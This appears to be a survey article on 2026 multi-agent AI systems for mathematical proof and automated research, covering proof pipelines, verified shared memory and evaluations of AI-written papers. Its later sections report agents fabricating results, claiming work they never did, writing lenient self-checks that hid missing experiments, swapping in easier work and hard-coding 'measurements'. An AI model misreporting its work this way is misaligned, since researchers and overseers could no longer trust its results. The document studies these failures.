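| Local review | One section proves its assigned claim | The other sections | Another attempt at that section |
| Global verification | The whole text proves the original theorem | Nothing | Repair or a new strategy |

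### What counts as ready

Each exploring agent writes a *strategy card* instead of a proof. The card sets out one main route to the theorem and at most two backup routes, separates proved facts from guesses, and names the first hard obstacle and the riskiest lemmas. A second agent raises objections to the card. The agent at the readiness gate then reads both the card and the objections, but may not improve the strategy or solve the problem.

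A route passes if its central mechanism is stable and its open claims are precise enough to assign to sections of a proof. Even the central lemma can be unproved, as long as its statement, its role and a plausible way to prove it are clear. Such a claim counts as a minor obligation, and the proof plan must give it a section. An open claim is major if settling it could change the route, the target or the main idea, or if nobody can see how to settle it. If there is even one major claim, the strategy goes back to exploration.

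A theorem that the system helped to prove illustrates the difference. In *The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares*, Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff (2026) studied formulas that fit data with only a few nonzero coefficients. Known fast algorithms can match the best formula with *k* coefficients by using about *k*κ coefficients, where κ measures how much more sensitive the fit is to some combinations of coefficients than to others. The theorem states that, if a standard hypothesis about networks holds, no fast algorithm can match it with only about *k*κ<sup>1−γ</sup> coefficients, for any fixed γ above zero.

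The proof turns a network into a data-fitting problem with one coefficient per node. If some group of *k* nodes has few links to the rest of the network, a good fit with *k* coefficients exists. If every group of *k* nodes has many outside links, even a fit with *L* times as many coefficients is poor. An algorithm that found a good fit with few coefficients could therefore tell the two kinds of network apart, which no fast algorithm can do if the hypothesis is true.

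In this construction, κ is at most 1 + 2/*c* for a small constant *c*, so in the simplest case *L* is (1 + 2/*c*)<sup>1−γ</sup>. Apart from a shared constant and negligible terms, the lowest possible fitting error is at most −*k*/*c* if a poorly connected group exists and at least −*Lk*/(½ + *c*) if none does. With *c* = 0.01 and γ = ½, these bounds are −100*k* and about −28*k*, which leaves a clear gap. With γ = 0, the second bound is about −394*k* and the gap vanishes. It has to vanish because algorithms that use about *k*κ coefficients exist.

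The hypothesis covers only groups of exactly *k* nodes, but an algorithm may return up to *Lk* coefficients. The proof therefore needs a lemma showing that poorly connected nodes make up only a tiny part of any larger group. Under the gate's rule, a strategy could pass with this lemma unproved, because the lemma is stated exactly and there is a concrete way to try to prove it, by drawing random groups of *k* nodes from the larger one. A doubt about whether κ stays bounded as the network grows would be major, since an unbounded κ would let the algorithm use more coefficients and could require a different construction. Lin and colleagues do not publish the strategy cards from their run, so outside readers can't tell how the gate classified these claims. They did the final check themselves, verifying and editing the finished proof.

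By a rough count, checking a strategy early can save many model calls. In the benchmark runs, exploration starts with 32 strategies and merges them into 16, then 8, 5 and finally 1. Each of these 62 documents takes one call to write and at least one to attack, so a round takes at least 124 calls. Every later stage starts with 16 candidates and takes at least 60. A proof with ten hard sections then needs about 720 calls: 60 for the plan, 600 for the sections and 60 for global verification. Another round of exploration therefore saves calls on average if it has a better than 17% chance of preventing a failed proof. The estimate leaves out retries, which increase the number of calls lost to a failed proof, and anything the agents learn from the failure.

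### From a plan to a checked proof

Once a strategy passes, an agent divides it into numbered sections and lists which earlier sections each one may use. These links form a dependency graph without loops. If sections 2 and 3 both rely only on section 1, agents can work on them at the same time. Some problems don't allow this. In the paper's programming contest example, four reasoning steps form a chain, and writing the program, which comes last, depends on all four.

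A local reviewer compares each section with its assigned claim and the sections it relies on, then marks it "ready", "conditional" or "rejected". Later sections may treat a claim as established only if its section is "ready", and a section with an admitted gap cannot receive that verdict. If a section fails, agents try again using the failed text and the criticism, while finished sections stay unchanged.

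A proof can be faulty even if every section is correct. The computer scientist Donald Knuth posed a problem about a grid of *m* × *m* × *m* points that wraps around at the edges, with three arrows leading out of each point, one along each axis. The task is to colour the arrows with three colours so that each colour traces a single loop through all *m*³ points. One section might correctly prove that every point has one outgoing arrow of each colour, and others might correctly describe the paths in different regions of the grid, but a colour could still form several shorter loops. For even *m*, Stellar Colosseum produced proof drafts of 46 and 75 pages for two different colourings.

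Global verification therefore compares the complete text with the original problem. Several agents look for missing cases, symbols that change meaning, and sections used under the wrong assumptions. They also see the local reviewers' doubts, so they can check whether a later section relies on a doubtful claim. One concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, even if most of the agents would accept it.

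If the strategy still offers a credible way to prove the theorem despite the defect, agents repair the affected sections and resubmit the whole proof. If the defect undermines the central idea, the system returns to exploration. In the sparse-fitting proof, forgetting the case where a group of nodes is empty would require a repair, while an unbounded κ would require a new strategy. While cleaning up the outline, agents may rewrite or delete sections but may not add any or introduce a new strategy, much as Arbor's executors may not replace the hypothesis they are testing.

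The system has no step between retrying a section and revising the whole plan. If a section keeps failing because its claim is badly chosen, agents keep attempting the same claim. *Stellar Colosseum* proposes letting agents split such a claim or change the claims next to it, but leaves this for future work.

### Objections that stay with a proposal

The attacks on strategy cards are part of a procedure that the system uses at every difficult stage. Agents write many candidates in parallel, and other agents check them for counterexamples, circular reasoning and misused theorems. Agents attacking a strategy may suggest a weaker claim but may not rewrite the strategy. They must also distinguish a refutation from a crash in the test program.

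The system keeps a candidate's objections attached when it combines that candidate with others. Counting objections would be a poor way to choose between candidates, because one with no objections may have faced a weak attack, and one with a precise objection may be easy to repair.

The system merges 128 candidates into one proposal over several rounds, because comparing all the candidates and their objections in one prompt would be unwieldy. To get from 128 candidates to 64, it gives each of 64 merging agents five randomly chosen candidates, and each agent writes one new proposal. The groups can overlap, and each candidate appears in (64 × 5)/128 = 2.5 groups on average.

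Because the groups overlap, a good idea has several chances to survive, but it can still be lost. A given candidate appears in none of the groups with probability (1 − 5/128)<sup>64</sup>, or about 8%, so around ten of the 128 drop out without any merging agent reading them. An idea with many variants can easily survive the loss of a few, but an unusual one may have only a single representative. *Stellar Colosseum* acknowledges that unusual directions can disappear and suggests merging similar strategies separately first. Preliminary runs looked promising, but the researchers have not tested this systematically.

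An agent that merges strategies must deal with every serious objection, not simply average the strategies or pick one. It can drop, weaken or repair the challenged claim, refute the objection with a specific mathematical reason, or pass the objection on. An agent that follows this rule cannot remove a doubt by rewriting the text around a weak lemma.

### Fifteen rounds on the unit-distance problem

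Each rejected proof goes into the next round with its criticism. Another agent collects useful findings from the wider search in a shared folder, including failed approaches, exactly where they failed and what conditions might let a variant work. The folder may contain unproved ideas with caveats, whereas Danus, a system with a similar shared memory, accepts only claims that a verifier has approved.

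The paper's best example of learning from failed routes is the system's work on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. In 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample, and mathematicians verified that some arrangements have at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero and infinitely many *n*.

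The Google team then gave Stellar Colosseum the same problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds of exploration, the agents used partial results, objections and failed attempts from earlier rounds to choose new directions. They produced a 22-page draft that used towers of ever larger number systems, and independently arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's proof.

*Stellar Colosseum* does not say which failed attempt contributed which idea, and it includes no comparison run without the memory of failures. The researchers already knew the conjecture was false, and the paper does not report that anyone has verified the draft. Lackenby's case is stronger evidence that a rejected proof can be useful, because he could name both the idea he kept and the gap he closed.

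### New theorems and benchmark scores

Besides the sparse-fitting theorem, *Stellar Colosseum* lists four new results to which the system contributed:

- To fit a low-dimensional subspace to a huge table, one can work with a small weighted sample of its rows. The system proved that an existing sampling rule needs a number of rows that grows with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε<sup>*p*</sup>, where ε is the permitted error and *p* > 2 sets how heavily large distances count. For *p* = 4 and ε = 0.01, the ε term shrinks by a factor of 10,000.
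- Search systems can represent a document by many vectors or by one. A new bound on how long the single vector must be nearly closes the gap to the best known construction.
- A method for compressing vectors no longer needs its second stage, and the main constant in its proven error bound falls by a factor of about 5.9.
- A new lower bound on the cost of factorizing the matrix that computes running totals comes within a factor of (log log *n*)<sup>3/2</sup> of the best known construction.

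Google's announcement (2026) reports seven solved open problems, more than the paper, which lists five results and two case studies, one of them the rediscovery of OpenAI's counterexample. The announcement credits Gemini 3.7 Flash, while the paper credits Gemini 3.1 Pro. The announcement also describes the solution to Knuth's problem as verified in Lean, but the paper mentions only proof drafts.

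*TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with 300 tasks built from papers at leading computer science conferences. Each task is to prove one statement, given definitions and earlier lemmas. Some of the lemmas can be hidden to make a task harder.

| Method | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think | 52.0% |
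| Stellar Colosseum with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% |
| Stellar Colosseum with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Pro | 68.0% |
| Stellar Colosseum, choosing between its two runs | 71.0% |

The system raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by almost 24 points, but it also used far more computation. The system solved nine more tasks than GPT-5.6 Pro, but with 300 tasks each score has a standard error of almost three points, so the two may be equally good. Claude Opus 5 ran out of tokens on 162 tasks and solved about 71% of those it finished, though these were probably easier.

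Choosing between the two runs solved 48 more tasks than the better run alone. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote eight critiques of the proof from the Gemini 3.1 Pro run. If Flash judged that proof correct in at least five of them, the system submitted it. Otherwise, it submitted the proof from the Flash run. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro's own verifier instead gave only 64.7%. When that model accepts its own proof, its verdicts are unanimous 93% of the time, so their agreement is weak evidence that the proof is correct. This supports the earlier suspicion that a reviewer shares blind spots with an author that runs on the same model. Every cutoff tried for the number of favorable critiques beat self-review, with results between 68.3% and 71.0%.

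The two papers report different figures for the share of tasks that at least one run solved. Paparas and colleagues give 72.3%, which implies that the critiques picked the right proof in 103 of the 107 cases where only one was right. *Stellar Colosseum* gives 77.3%, which implies that they did so in 118 of 137 cases. The higher figure is more plausible, because the critiques distinguish right from wrong proofs well but far from perfectly.

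All these scores depend on an automated grader, which is given the published proof and tolerates trivial omissions. A cheap model checks each proof four times and must accept it at least three times. The grader agreed with experts on more than 90% of 100 proofs, half of which were correct. Paparas and colleagues call these proofs held out, but also describe tuning the grader's prompt on them, so its accuracy on new proofs could be lower. If the grader's accuracy were exactly 90% on that sample, a score of 71% could correspond to a true rate from 64%, if all its errors were false acceptances, to 89%, if all were false rejections.

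In a separate evaluation on 222 problems from the programming site Codeforces, hidden tests decided whether a solution was correct. The system solved 218 when it could compile its programs and run them on sample inputs and its own tests, and 213 when it could not. *Stellar Colosseum* does not report how many Gemini 3.1 Pro would have solved alone.

Neither benchmark measures the value of the readiness gate. Measuring it would require a second run, with the same total computation, in which every strategy goes straight to the proof plan.

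### Zero tolerance in ReasFlow

The readiness gate can accept an unproved lemma, but *ReasFlow* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rejects a finished proof for any issue, however small. The system, developed at Peking University, writes papers in applied mathematics. One agent proves a lemma, and a verifier agent checks the proof. A single unjustified step, an ambiguous symbol or leftover notes from the proving agent's thinking is enough to fail it. The verifier returns a list of issues, and the proving agent revises the lemma until it passes.

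The verifier also rejects results that are true but weaker than they should be. Suppose *n* machines each make an independent measurement with variance σ². The variance of their average is σ²/*n*, but language models often give only the bound σ². With 100 machines, that bound is 100 times too large, which can make an algorithm look much slower than it is.

Zero tolerance makes endless reviews more likely, because a single false alarm can fail a sound proof. Endless reviews are already a known problem in the AI co-mathematician. If each review raised an average of three independent false alarms, a sound proof would need about 20 rounds to pass, and a limit that allowed this many would give flawed proofs just as many chances to get past the reviewer. The described workflow sends a failed proof back to the proving agent rather than returning to the proof plan, so a flawed plan could keep the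 loop going until the user steps in.

The case studies show that agents can satisfy such a strict verifier on ambitious problems. ReasFlow produced five papers on optimisation algorithms, all with proofs of how fast the algorithms converge. One paper presents an algorithm for federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without pooling their data. Without noise, the algorithm's proven error shrinks in proportion to 1/*T* after *T* rounds, compared with 1/√*T* for an earlier method designed by people. Another algorithm matches the theoretical limit for its class of problems up to logarithmic factors. Experts supplied the initial ideas and could ask for refinements during the work, but afterwards they changed only the presentation.

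He and colleagues report that the verifier caught circular arguments, hidden assumptions and mishandled boundary cases. They do not say how often, and they did not run the system without the verifier. They also warn that accepted proofs may still contain errors and need a human check.

Their own evaluation gives reason to take that warning seriously. Three AI reviewers gave ReasFlow with GPT-5.4 an average of 90.7 out of 100 on one convergence proof, compared with 73 for QED, the best competitor. But when ReasFlow ran on GPT-5.1, the same reviewers disagreed widely about its proof, scoring it 93, 45 and 100.

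## Shared memory that admits only checked claims

If ReasFlow's verifier passes a faulty lemma, the damage may stay within one paper, but an error in a memory shared by many agents can spread much further. Suppose an agent is investigating why a website keeps logging its users out. It saves the note "sessions end early because the cache is too small", but the real cause is a server whose clock runs fast. A second agent retrieves the note, enlarges the cache, happens to see fewer logouts that afternoon and records that the fix works. A third agent finds two notes that agree, so it doesn't check the clock.

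*From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how agents that keep reusing the same context can settle on a false claim, and *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) warns that they can mistake their agreement for evidence. A false lemma does similar harm in mathematics, because later proofs that use it can be valid at every step without establishing their conclusions.

### How Danus adds and removes facts

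Danus, a mathematical research system from July 2026, keeps a shared graph of facts that only checked claims can enter. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Danus*, describe three kinds of agent: a main agent that plans, three to nine workers that search for proofs, and a verifier that checks them. Each fact in the graph consists of a statement, its proof and links to the other facts that the proof uses. A simple graph might contain these four:

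| Fact | Statement | Uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The square of an odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8 | – |
| B | The sum of two odd squares leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8 | A |
| C | The sum of two odd squares is never divisible by 4 | B |
| D | The sum of two even squares is always divisible by 4 | – |

To add claim B, which relies on claim A, to the graph, a worker submits B's statement, its proof and A's identifier. A fresh copy of the verifier, with no memory of earlier drafts, checks the proof and can look up A. If it finds a fault, the worker revises the proof and submits it again. Once B is in the graph, another worker can build claim C on it by reading only B's statement, so each agent has less to read.

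Suppose someone then finds a mistake in the proof of A. Danus removes A and everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly, so B and C disappear and D stays. C may still be true, but the graph no longer contains a sound proof of it. A worker can prove it another way and resubmit it.

Plans, dead ends, counterexamples and advice from a stronger model, GPT-5.5 Pro, go into a separate memory that all agents can read but should not treat as true. Like Arbor's tree of insights, this memory helps agents avoid repeating failures. Shurui Liu, one of the developers, explains in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that the agents' tools enforce this separation. For example, the main agent has no command for submitting a fact. Arbor, by contrast, relies on instructions to keep its executors away from the held-out test.

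### Six proofs and one withdrawal

Liu, Gao and their team tried Danus on six research problems in algebraic geometry, singularity theory and combinatorics, and it produced a proof for each. Human help ranged from none to a few hints or corrections. In one case, Danus needed about 90 minutes and no mathematical guidance to prove a conjecture about how fast a sequence called the Matryoshka numbers grows. For four of the problems, the paper gives both the size of the graph and the number of facts behind the final theorem:

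| Problem | Verified facts | Facts behind the theorem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matryoshka numbers | 100 | 37 |
| Index conjecture for foliations | 784 | 77 |
| Weighted homogeneous singularities | 687 | about 10 |
| Tangent classes of matroids | 3,157 | 664 |

Shurui Liu gives 499 facts rather than 664 for the last problem. Either way, the theorem depends on hundreds of facts, in chains up to 54 deep, so even a low rate of false acceptance would matter. If one fact in a thousand were false, independently of the others, the chance that all 664 are true would be 0.999<sup>664</sup>, or about 51%. If one in a hundred were false, the chance would be about 0.1%.

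Liu and colleagues report only a few verifier errors. But the experts checked the finished papers, so they could have missed errors among the thousands of unused facts. Shurui Liu lists occasional false acceptances among the system's limitations.

The only withdrawal came in the singularities project. Danus had relied on a publication with an incorrect definition of "nilpotent", which the verifier missed because it treats cited publications as correct. Human experts found the error when they read the finished manuscript. Danus then removed 23 facts, found a correct reference and rebuilt the proof. The recorded dependencies made the repair easier, but they could not reveal the error.

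In the matroid project, Danus declared the problem solved after proving a version with rational numbers, although the question was about integers. The experts noticed, and Danus then proved the integer version. A graph of sound facts can therefore still lack the theorem the user wanted, as in the Lean projects.

The closest comparison with a simpler design also comes from the matroid problem, which Rethlas, the predecessor of Danus, failed to solve in all three attempts. Rethlas runs a single worker and a verifier in a loop, and it used the same models as Danus for those two roles. Liu and colleagues attribute Danus's success to the way it organises the work. However, Danus also had seven workers, about 50 hours of active running time and 13 consultations with GPT-5.5 Pro, so extra computation may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues did not test Danus with a graph that accepts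 unchecked claims.

A successor called Pharos, from September 2026, keeps the graph but gives stronger models larger steps to prove. Its workers spend one to two hours on a fact instead of about ten minutes. In one project, its graph held 273 facts, of which the final proof used four. Having fewer steps leaves fewer places for an error to enter, but the proof of each step is longer and presumably harder to check.

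### ConsistencyGate and facts from conversations

Most of what agents remember has no proof. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, July 2026) checks whether a fact matches the text from which an agent extracted it. A language model rates how well the text supports the fact five times, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gate admits the fact if the average is at least 0.7. If a conversation says Alice graduated in 2012, "Alice graduated in 2015" should get a low rating.

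They tested the gate on three benchmarks in which half of the candidate facts are false. *Contamination* is the share of admitted facts that are false, *precision* is the share that are true, and *recall* is the share of all true facts that the gate admits. MemContam consists of short artificial texts. The other two use long conversations (LoCoMo-Contam) and chats between people with described personas (MSC-Contam). The last column follows from the published rates:

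| Benchmark | Contamination | Precision | Recall | False facts admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MemContam | 1.2% | 98.8% | 100% | 12 of 1,000 |
| LoCoMo-Contam | 34.1% | 65.9% | 58% | 15 of 50 |
| MSC-Contam | 36.7% | 63.3% | 93% | 22 of 41 |

The gate reduced contamination from the 50% seen when memory stores everything, while rejecting facts at random barely helped. But the gate still admitted more than half of the false facts on MSC-Contam, even though Zhang and Li had already put the true versions in memory, where it could search for them. On LoCoMo-Contam, it rejected 21 of 50 true facts, because the conversations often only implied them or spread the evidence over many turns.

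These figures are for the model Qwen2.5-32B. With Llama-3.3-70B, contamination fell to 19.0% on LoCoMo-Contam and 32.1% on MSC-Contam. Zhang and Li treat the strong MemContam result as an upper bound because MemContam's texts are unambiguous and some of its false facts contain an obvious contradiction.

### Why asking again does not help

Averaging several ratings, like taking a majority vote among reviewers, reduces random variation but not systematic error. If ratings of a false claim have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of *K* independent ratings also has mean μ, but its standard deviation is σ/√*K*. Suppose a model's ratings of a false claim are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The claim's chance of passing the 0.7 threshold then rises from about 75% with one rating to 93% with five and 98% with ten.

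In Zhang and Li's tests on MemContam, increasing the number of ratings from one to ten reduced Qwen's contamination only from 6.9% to 5.6%, while raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced it from 6.9% to 1.2%. Zhang and Li acknowledge that consistency is only a proxy for correctness, and that a model may approve a plausible falsehood every time if judging it requires knowledge that the text lacks.

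Adding other agents doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that false claims could get into memory through agreement, consistency or a source's authority. Whether the gate admitted a claim depended more on the form of the second source than on whether the claim was true.

Changing the question that checkers are asked may help more. OSVerify, a proof checker that Shurui Liu also describes, has one agent propose specific errors and another decide whether each is real. On attempted solutions to research problems, it rejected 58% of the invalid ones, while a vote among 16 reviews by the same model rejected 36%, with false rejections limited to 5% for both methods. OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof about the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, after twelve rounds of checks by several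 AI models had found none.

### MemGuard and failures as warnings

ConsistencyGate discards its rating once it has made a decision, but MemGuard (Wang, Dong and colleagues, August 2026) stores the verdict and the verifier's confidence with each memory and keeps using them. *MemGuard* gives the example of an agent that has to edit an entry in an online table. The agent filters the table, edits the first row and sees a confirmation message, but never checks that it has the right row. If it saves "edit the first row" as a lesson, a later agent will change the wrong entry when the table has a different order.

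MemGuard's verifier scores such a run from 1 to 5 on four questions: did the agent complete the task, does the evidence support the result, were the actions valid, and does the lesson apply elsewhere? It converts each score *v* to (*v* − 1)/4 and takes the average. In this example, the scores are 3, 3, 3 and 2, so the result is

(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 4 ≈ 0.44.

A memory becomes active only if its average is at least 0.70 and its confidence is at least 0.60. Borderline runs get two more readings, one focused on evidence and one on risks. MemGuard keeps the table lesson as a warning to check the row's identity before editing. This warning gives later agents a condition to check, unlike a simple register of failed attempts.

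The stored verdict later affects which memories an agent sees, which of two conflicting memories takes priority and when MemGuard archives a memory. For each new task, the agent receives at most five ordinary memories, two summaries and two warnings.

Wang and colleagues tested MemGuard with four language models on command-line, programming and web tasks. They compared it with ReasoningBank, an earlier memory system, and with a filter that uses the verifier once and then forgets its verdict. They also removed parts of MemGuard in turn. Averaged over the four models, the success rates in percent were:

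| Version | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Bench Verified | WebArena | Mind2Web |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 58.3 | 74.0 | 43.2 | 39.7 |
| ReasoningBank | 62.4 | 77.8 | 49.4 | 43.3 |
| One-time filter | 62.8 | 78.7 | 53.0 | 44.7 |
| MemGuard without admission check | 62.0 | 77.8 | 50.9 | 44.5 |
| MemGuard without later management | 61.0 | 76.2 | 48.6 | 43.0 |
| Full MemGuard | 65.2 | 80.7 | 55.6 | 48.0 |

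The full system had the highest success rate in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. With Qwen-3.5-Plus, removing only the warnings lowered the success rate by 1.1 to 1.9 points. MemGuard used slightly fewer tokens than ReasoningBank because its agents needed fewer steps.

MemGuard's advantage over ReasoningBank grew as the memory filled up. On 2,294 programming issues in chronological order, the two systems solved the same share of the first fifth, but MemGuard solved 5.9 percentage points more of the last fifth.

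Wang and colleagues audited 800 of the verifier's decisions and found 60 in which it had wrongly accepted a memory. MemGuard's other checks kept 38 of these memories from becoming active. Agents retrieved 18 of the remaining 22, acted on 12 and failed a task in six of those cases. MemGuard also lost less performance than the one-time filter when the researchers corrupted 30% of the verdicts at random. They caution that this doesn't show how MemGuard would perform with systematic errors, which repeated ratings miss.

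### AutoSci and what a project leaves behind

When a research project ends, someone has to decide which of its notes should influence the next one. *AUTOSCI* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system with a long-term memory for papers, concepts and methods, and a separate active memory for a project's ideas, experiments, manuscripts and reviews. Each item in the active memory has a status, such as "testing", "validated" or "failed" for an idea.

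A new project draws on AutoSci's long-term memory for background. When an active item reaches a final status, AutoSci can write what it learned back to that memory, including unresolved limitations and failed attempts, as long as the record says that they failed.

Every write to either memory must pass a check called Trust Guard. A program checks the format and links, and a reviewer agent checks the evidence and whether the entry is consistent with what is already stored. The result is PASS, WARN or BLOCK, and blocked entries stay in quarantine until someone resolves the problem. The consistency check may count against a correct finding that contradicts an older, false entry.

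Qian and colleagues ran AutoSci on two projects, one on software for graphics processors and one on drug discovery. They don't say how many entries Trust Guard blocked or report a run without it. The two fields also have little in common, so the projects give almost no evidence on whether remembered findings help later research.

### Excluding doubtful claims or labelling them

MemGuard's results favour combining exclusion with labelling. The full system beat the one-time filter, which only excludes, by 2.5 points on average. The version without the admission check, which comes closest to relying on labels alone, did worse than the filter in 12 of the 16 combinations. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of labels, because the full system also merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and stores warnings. The version without later management still screened its memories but scored below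 the filter on all four benchmarks, so it must differ from the filter in other ways too.

Whether it is better to label doubtful claims or exclude them also depends on how agents use them. A label is enough for advice that an agent can check before acting, such as where to look for a bug. It is less useful for the premises of a proof, because small risks add up over many steps, and an agent that sees "95%" on each claim may not notice. Danus therefore keeps doubtful claims out of the graph but leaves them in the other memory as ideas.

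Keeping rejected claims with a label would also have kept the 21 true facts that ConsistencyGate discarded on LoCoMo-Contam. It would have kept 35 false claims too, so an agent that trusted the rejected claims without checking them would be wrong more often than right.

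## AI-written papers and the evidence behind their claims

A published paper is also a kind of shared memory, because other researchers rely on its claims without repeating the experiments. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can write papers that deserve this trust. Current and former scientists at US national laboratories proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers. None met all the study's conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check.

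The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and every condition they had to meet, and they had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it up to five times so it could review and improve its work. The failures therefore can't be explained by hidden requirements or lack of time.

### What the scientists required

One task was to find a better way of choosing the next measurement in an X-ray experiment. For the top rating, a new method had to match the final accuracy of two existing methods with at most half the measurements, on at least four of five test functions. Lee and colleagues turned such requirements into lists of questions, and each paper had to satisfy three conditions:

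- **Integrity:** the paper contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims. For example, every number must trace back to a log.
- **Completeness:** the required files are there, such as training logs and a plan written before the final experiments.
- **Sufficiency:** the results meet the standard the scientist set.

GPT-6 Astra answered each question four times, and a paper passed a question only if at least three of the answers were favourable. A paper met a condition only if it passed every question under it.

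| Model | Papers that passed integrity (of 15) | Integrity questions passed | Other questions passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
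| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

Only one of the 21 papers that passed the integrity check was also complete, and no paper was sufficient. The strict rule explains few of the 114 integrity failures, since allowing a paper to fail one question in ten would raise the number that pass only from 21 to 31. Of the papers that failed, 90 did not match their own code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done.

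Newer models did much better than their predecessors, for example Claude Opus 5.5 compared with Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra's lead is less certain, because it graded its own papers and may have missed the same flaws as a grader that it missed as an author. Lee and colleagues also asked the scientists to assess some of the papers. The automated judge agreed with all 41 of their judgments on whether a paper had met its goal, but with only 64% of the criticisms that the questions on overall scientific quality covered. The scientists did not compare the papers with the logs, so their assessments don't confirm the integrity verdicts. GPT-6 Astra graded 52 papers four times each and gave the same integrity verdict every time for 87% of them.

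Some false claims are minor. In the X-ray task, Claude Opus 4.8 said it had run all its main methods with ten random seeds, but it had run one of them, a fixed measuring grid, only once. The grid involves no randomness, so nine more runs would have given the same result.

### A checker that used the wrong list

Claude Fable 5 made a more serious mistake in another run. It planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program for launching experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a checker to confirm that all experiments had finished, but copied the list of experiments from the launcher instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent kept trusting this result in later reviews.

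A list taken from the original plan would have made the error easy to catch. DeepMind's AI co-mathematician guards against a similar mistake by having a reviewer approve the expected answers in a program's tests.

Lee and colleagues inspected 64 runs and found overly lenient self-checks in 58. In 34 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of trying again, and in 21 it replaced required work with something easier. All six runs without lenient self-checks came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced 12 of the 64 runs. The sample did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. An agent's longer runs were no more likely to satisfy the conditions than its shorter ones.

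### When reviewers can see the code

A reader who has only the paper can't tell that four experiments are missing. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this matters. Its test environment, ResearchArena, let three coding agents choose a research question, run the experiments and write the paper. The agents produced 117 papers on 13 computer science topics for about $9 each.

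An AI reviewer first scored the papers from the text alone, on the ten-point scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The three coding agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs, which they could read but not change. Finally, the researchers compared papers and files themselves:

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
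| Score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Results or settings contradict the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Plan and experiments differ | 18% | 21% | 33% |

A reviewer that read only the text scored Claude Code's papers slightly above the average human submission to ICLR (5.42). But the reviewer was also unreliable on human papers, and recommended accepting 52% of those that ICLR had rejected. It would have accepted 23 of the 117 AI-written papers, although Zhang and colleagues concluded that none met the standard of a leading conference.

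The reviewers also changed in the second round, so the lower scores cannot be attributed to the code and logs alone. Kimi Code gave Claude Code's papers an average of 6.2, higher than their text-only average, while Codex gave them 2.9. The change in Claude Code's lead over Codex is more informative. It shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09, as one would expect if access to the files exposed Claude Code's more frequent mismatches.

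The researchers found three kinds of failure. The first is *fabrication*, where the paper reports results or methods that the files do not support. One paper by Claude Code claimed tests on 87 benchmark programs, but the files covered only 20. In a paper by Kimi Code, the program hard-coded the desired results and added random variation to them to produce "measurements".

*Underpowered* experiments are too small to support their conclusions, such as those that use one small dataset or a single random seed. This was Codex's main weakness. It often called its papers pilot studies and reported them accurately, but one tested an image-recognition idea with a single model on one set of small images. When Codex used much faster machines to repeat the topics that need graphics processors, its average score fell from 4.50 to 4.26.

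In a *plan/execution mismatch*, the agent leaves out part of its own plan, such as a comparison with an existing method. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, 13 per paper on average, and failed to carry out its plan more often than the other agents. These models are several generations old, but *Into the Unknown* found the same kinds of failure in newer ones.

### YouRA and its state file

An agent that writes a paper after many hours of work may no longer have the early results in its context, and can invent plausible numbers to fill the gaps. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) describes a system that keeps the state of the whole project in one file. For each hypothesis, the file contains the required checks and their results, where the evidence is, and what the agents learned. It also lists failed hypotheses and records every change with its time and author.

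YouRA splits its main hypothesis into three to seven smaller ones, each with gates marked "must work" or "should work". A hypothesis cannot advance until it passes every "must work" gate, but a failed "should work" gate can be documented as a limitation. A separate language model, GPT-5.2, decides what happens next. It reads a short summary of the state file and the latest stage's output, but not the working agent's conversation, so the agent's own account of its progress has less influence on the decision.

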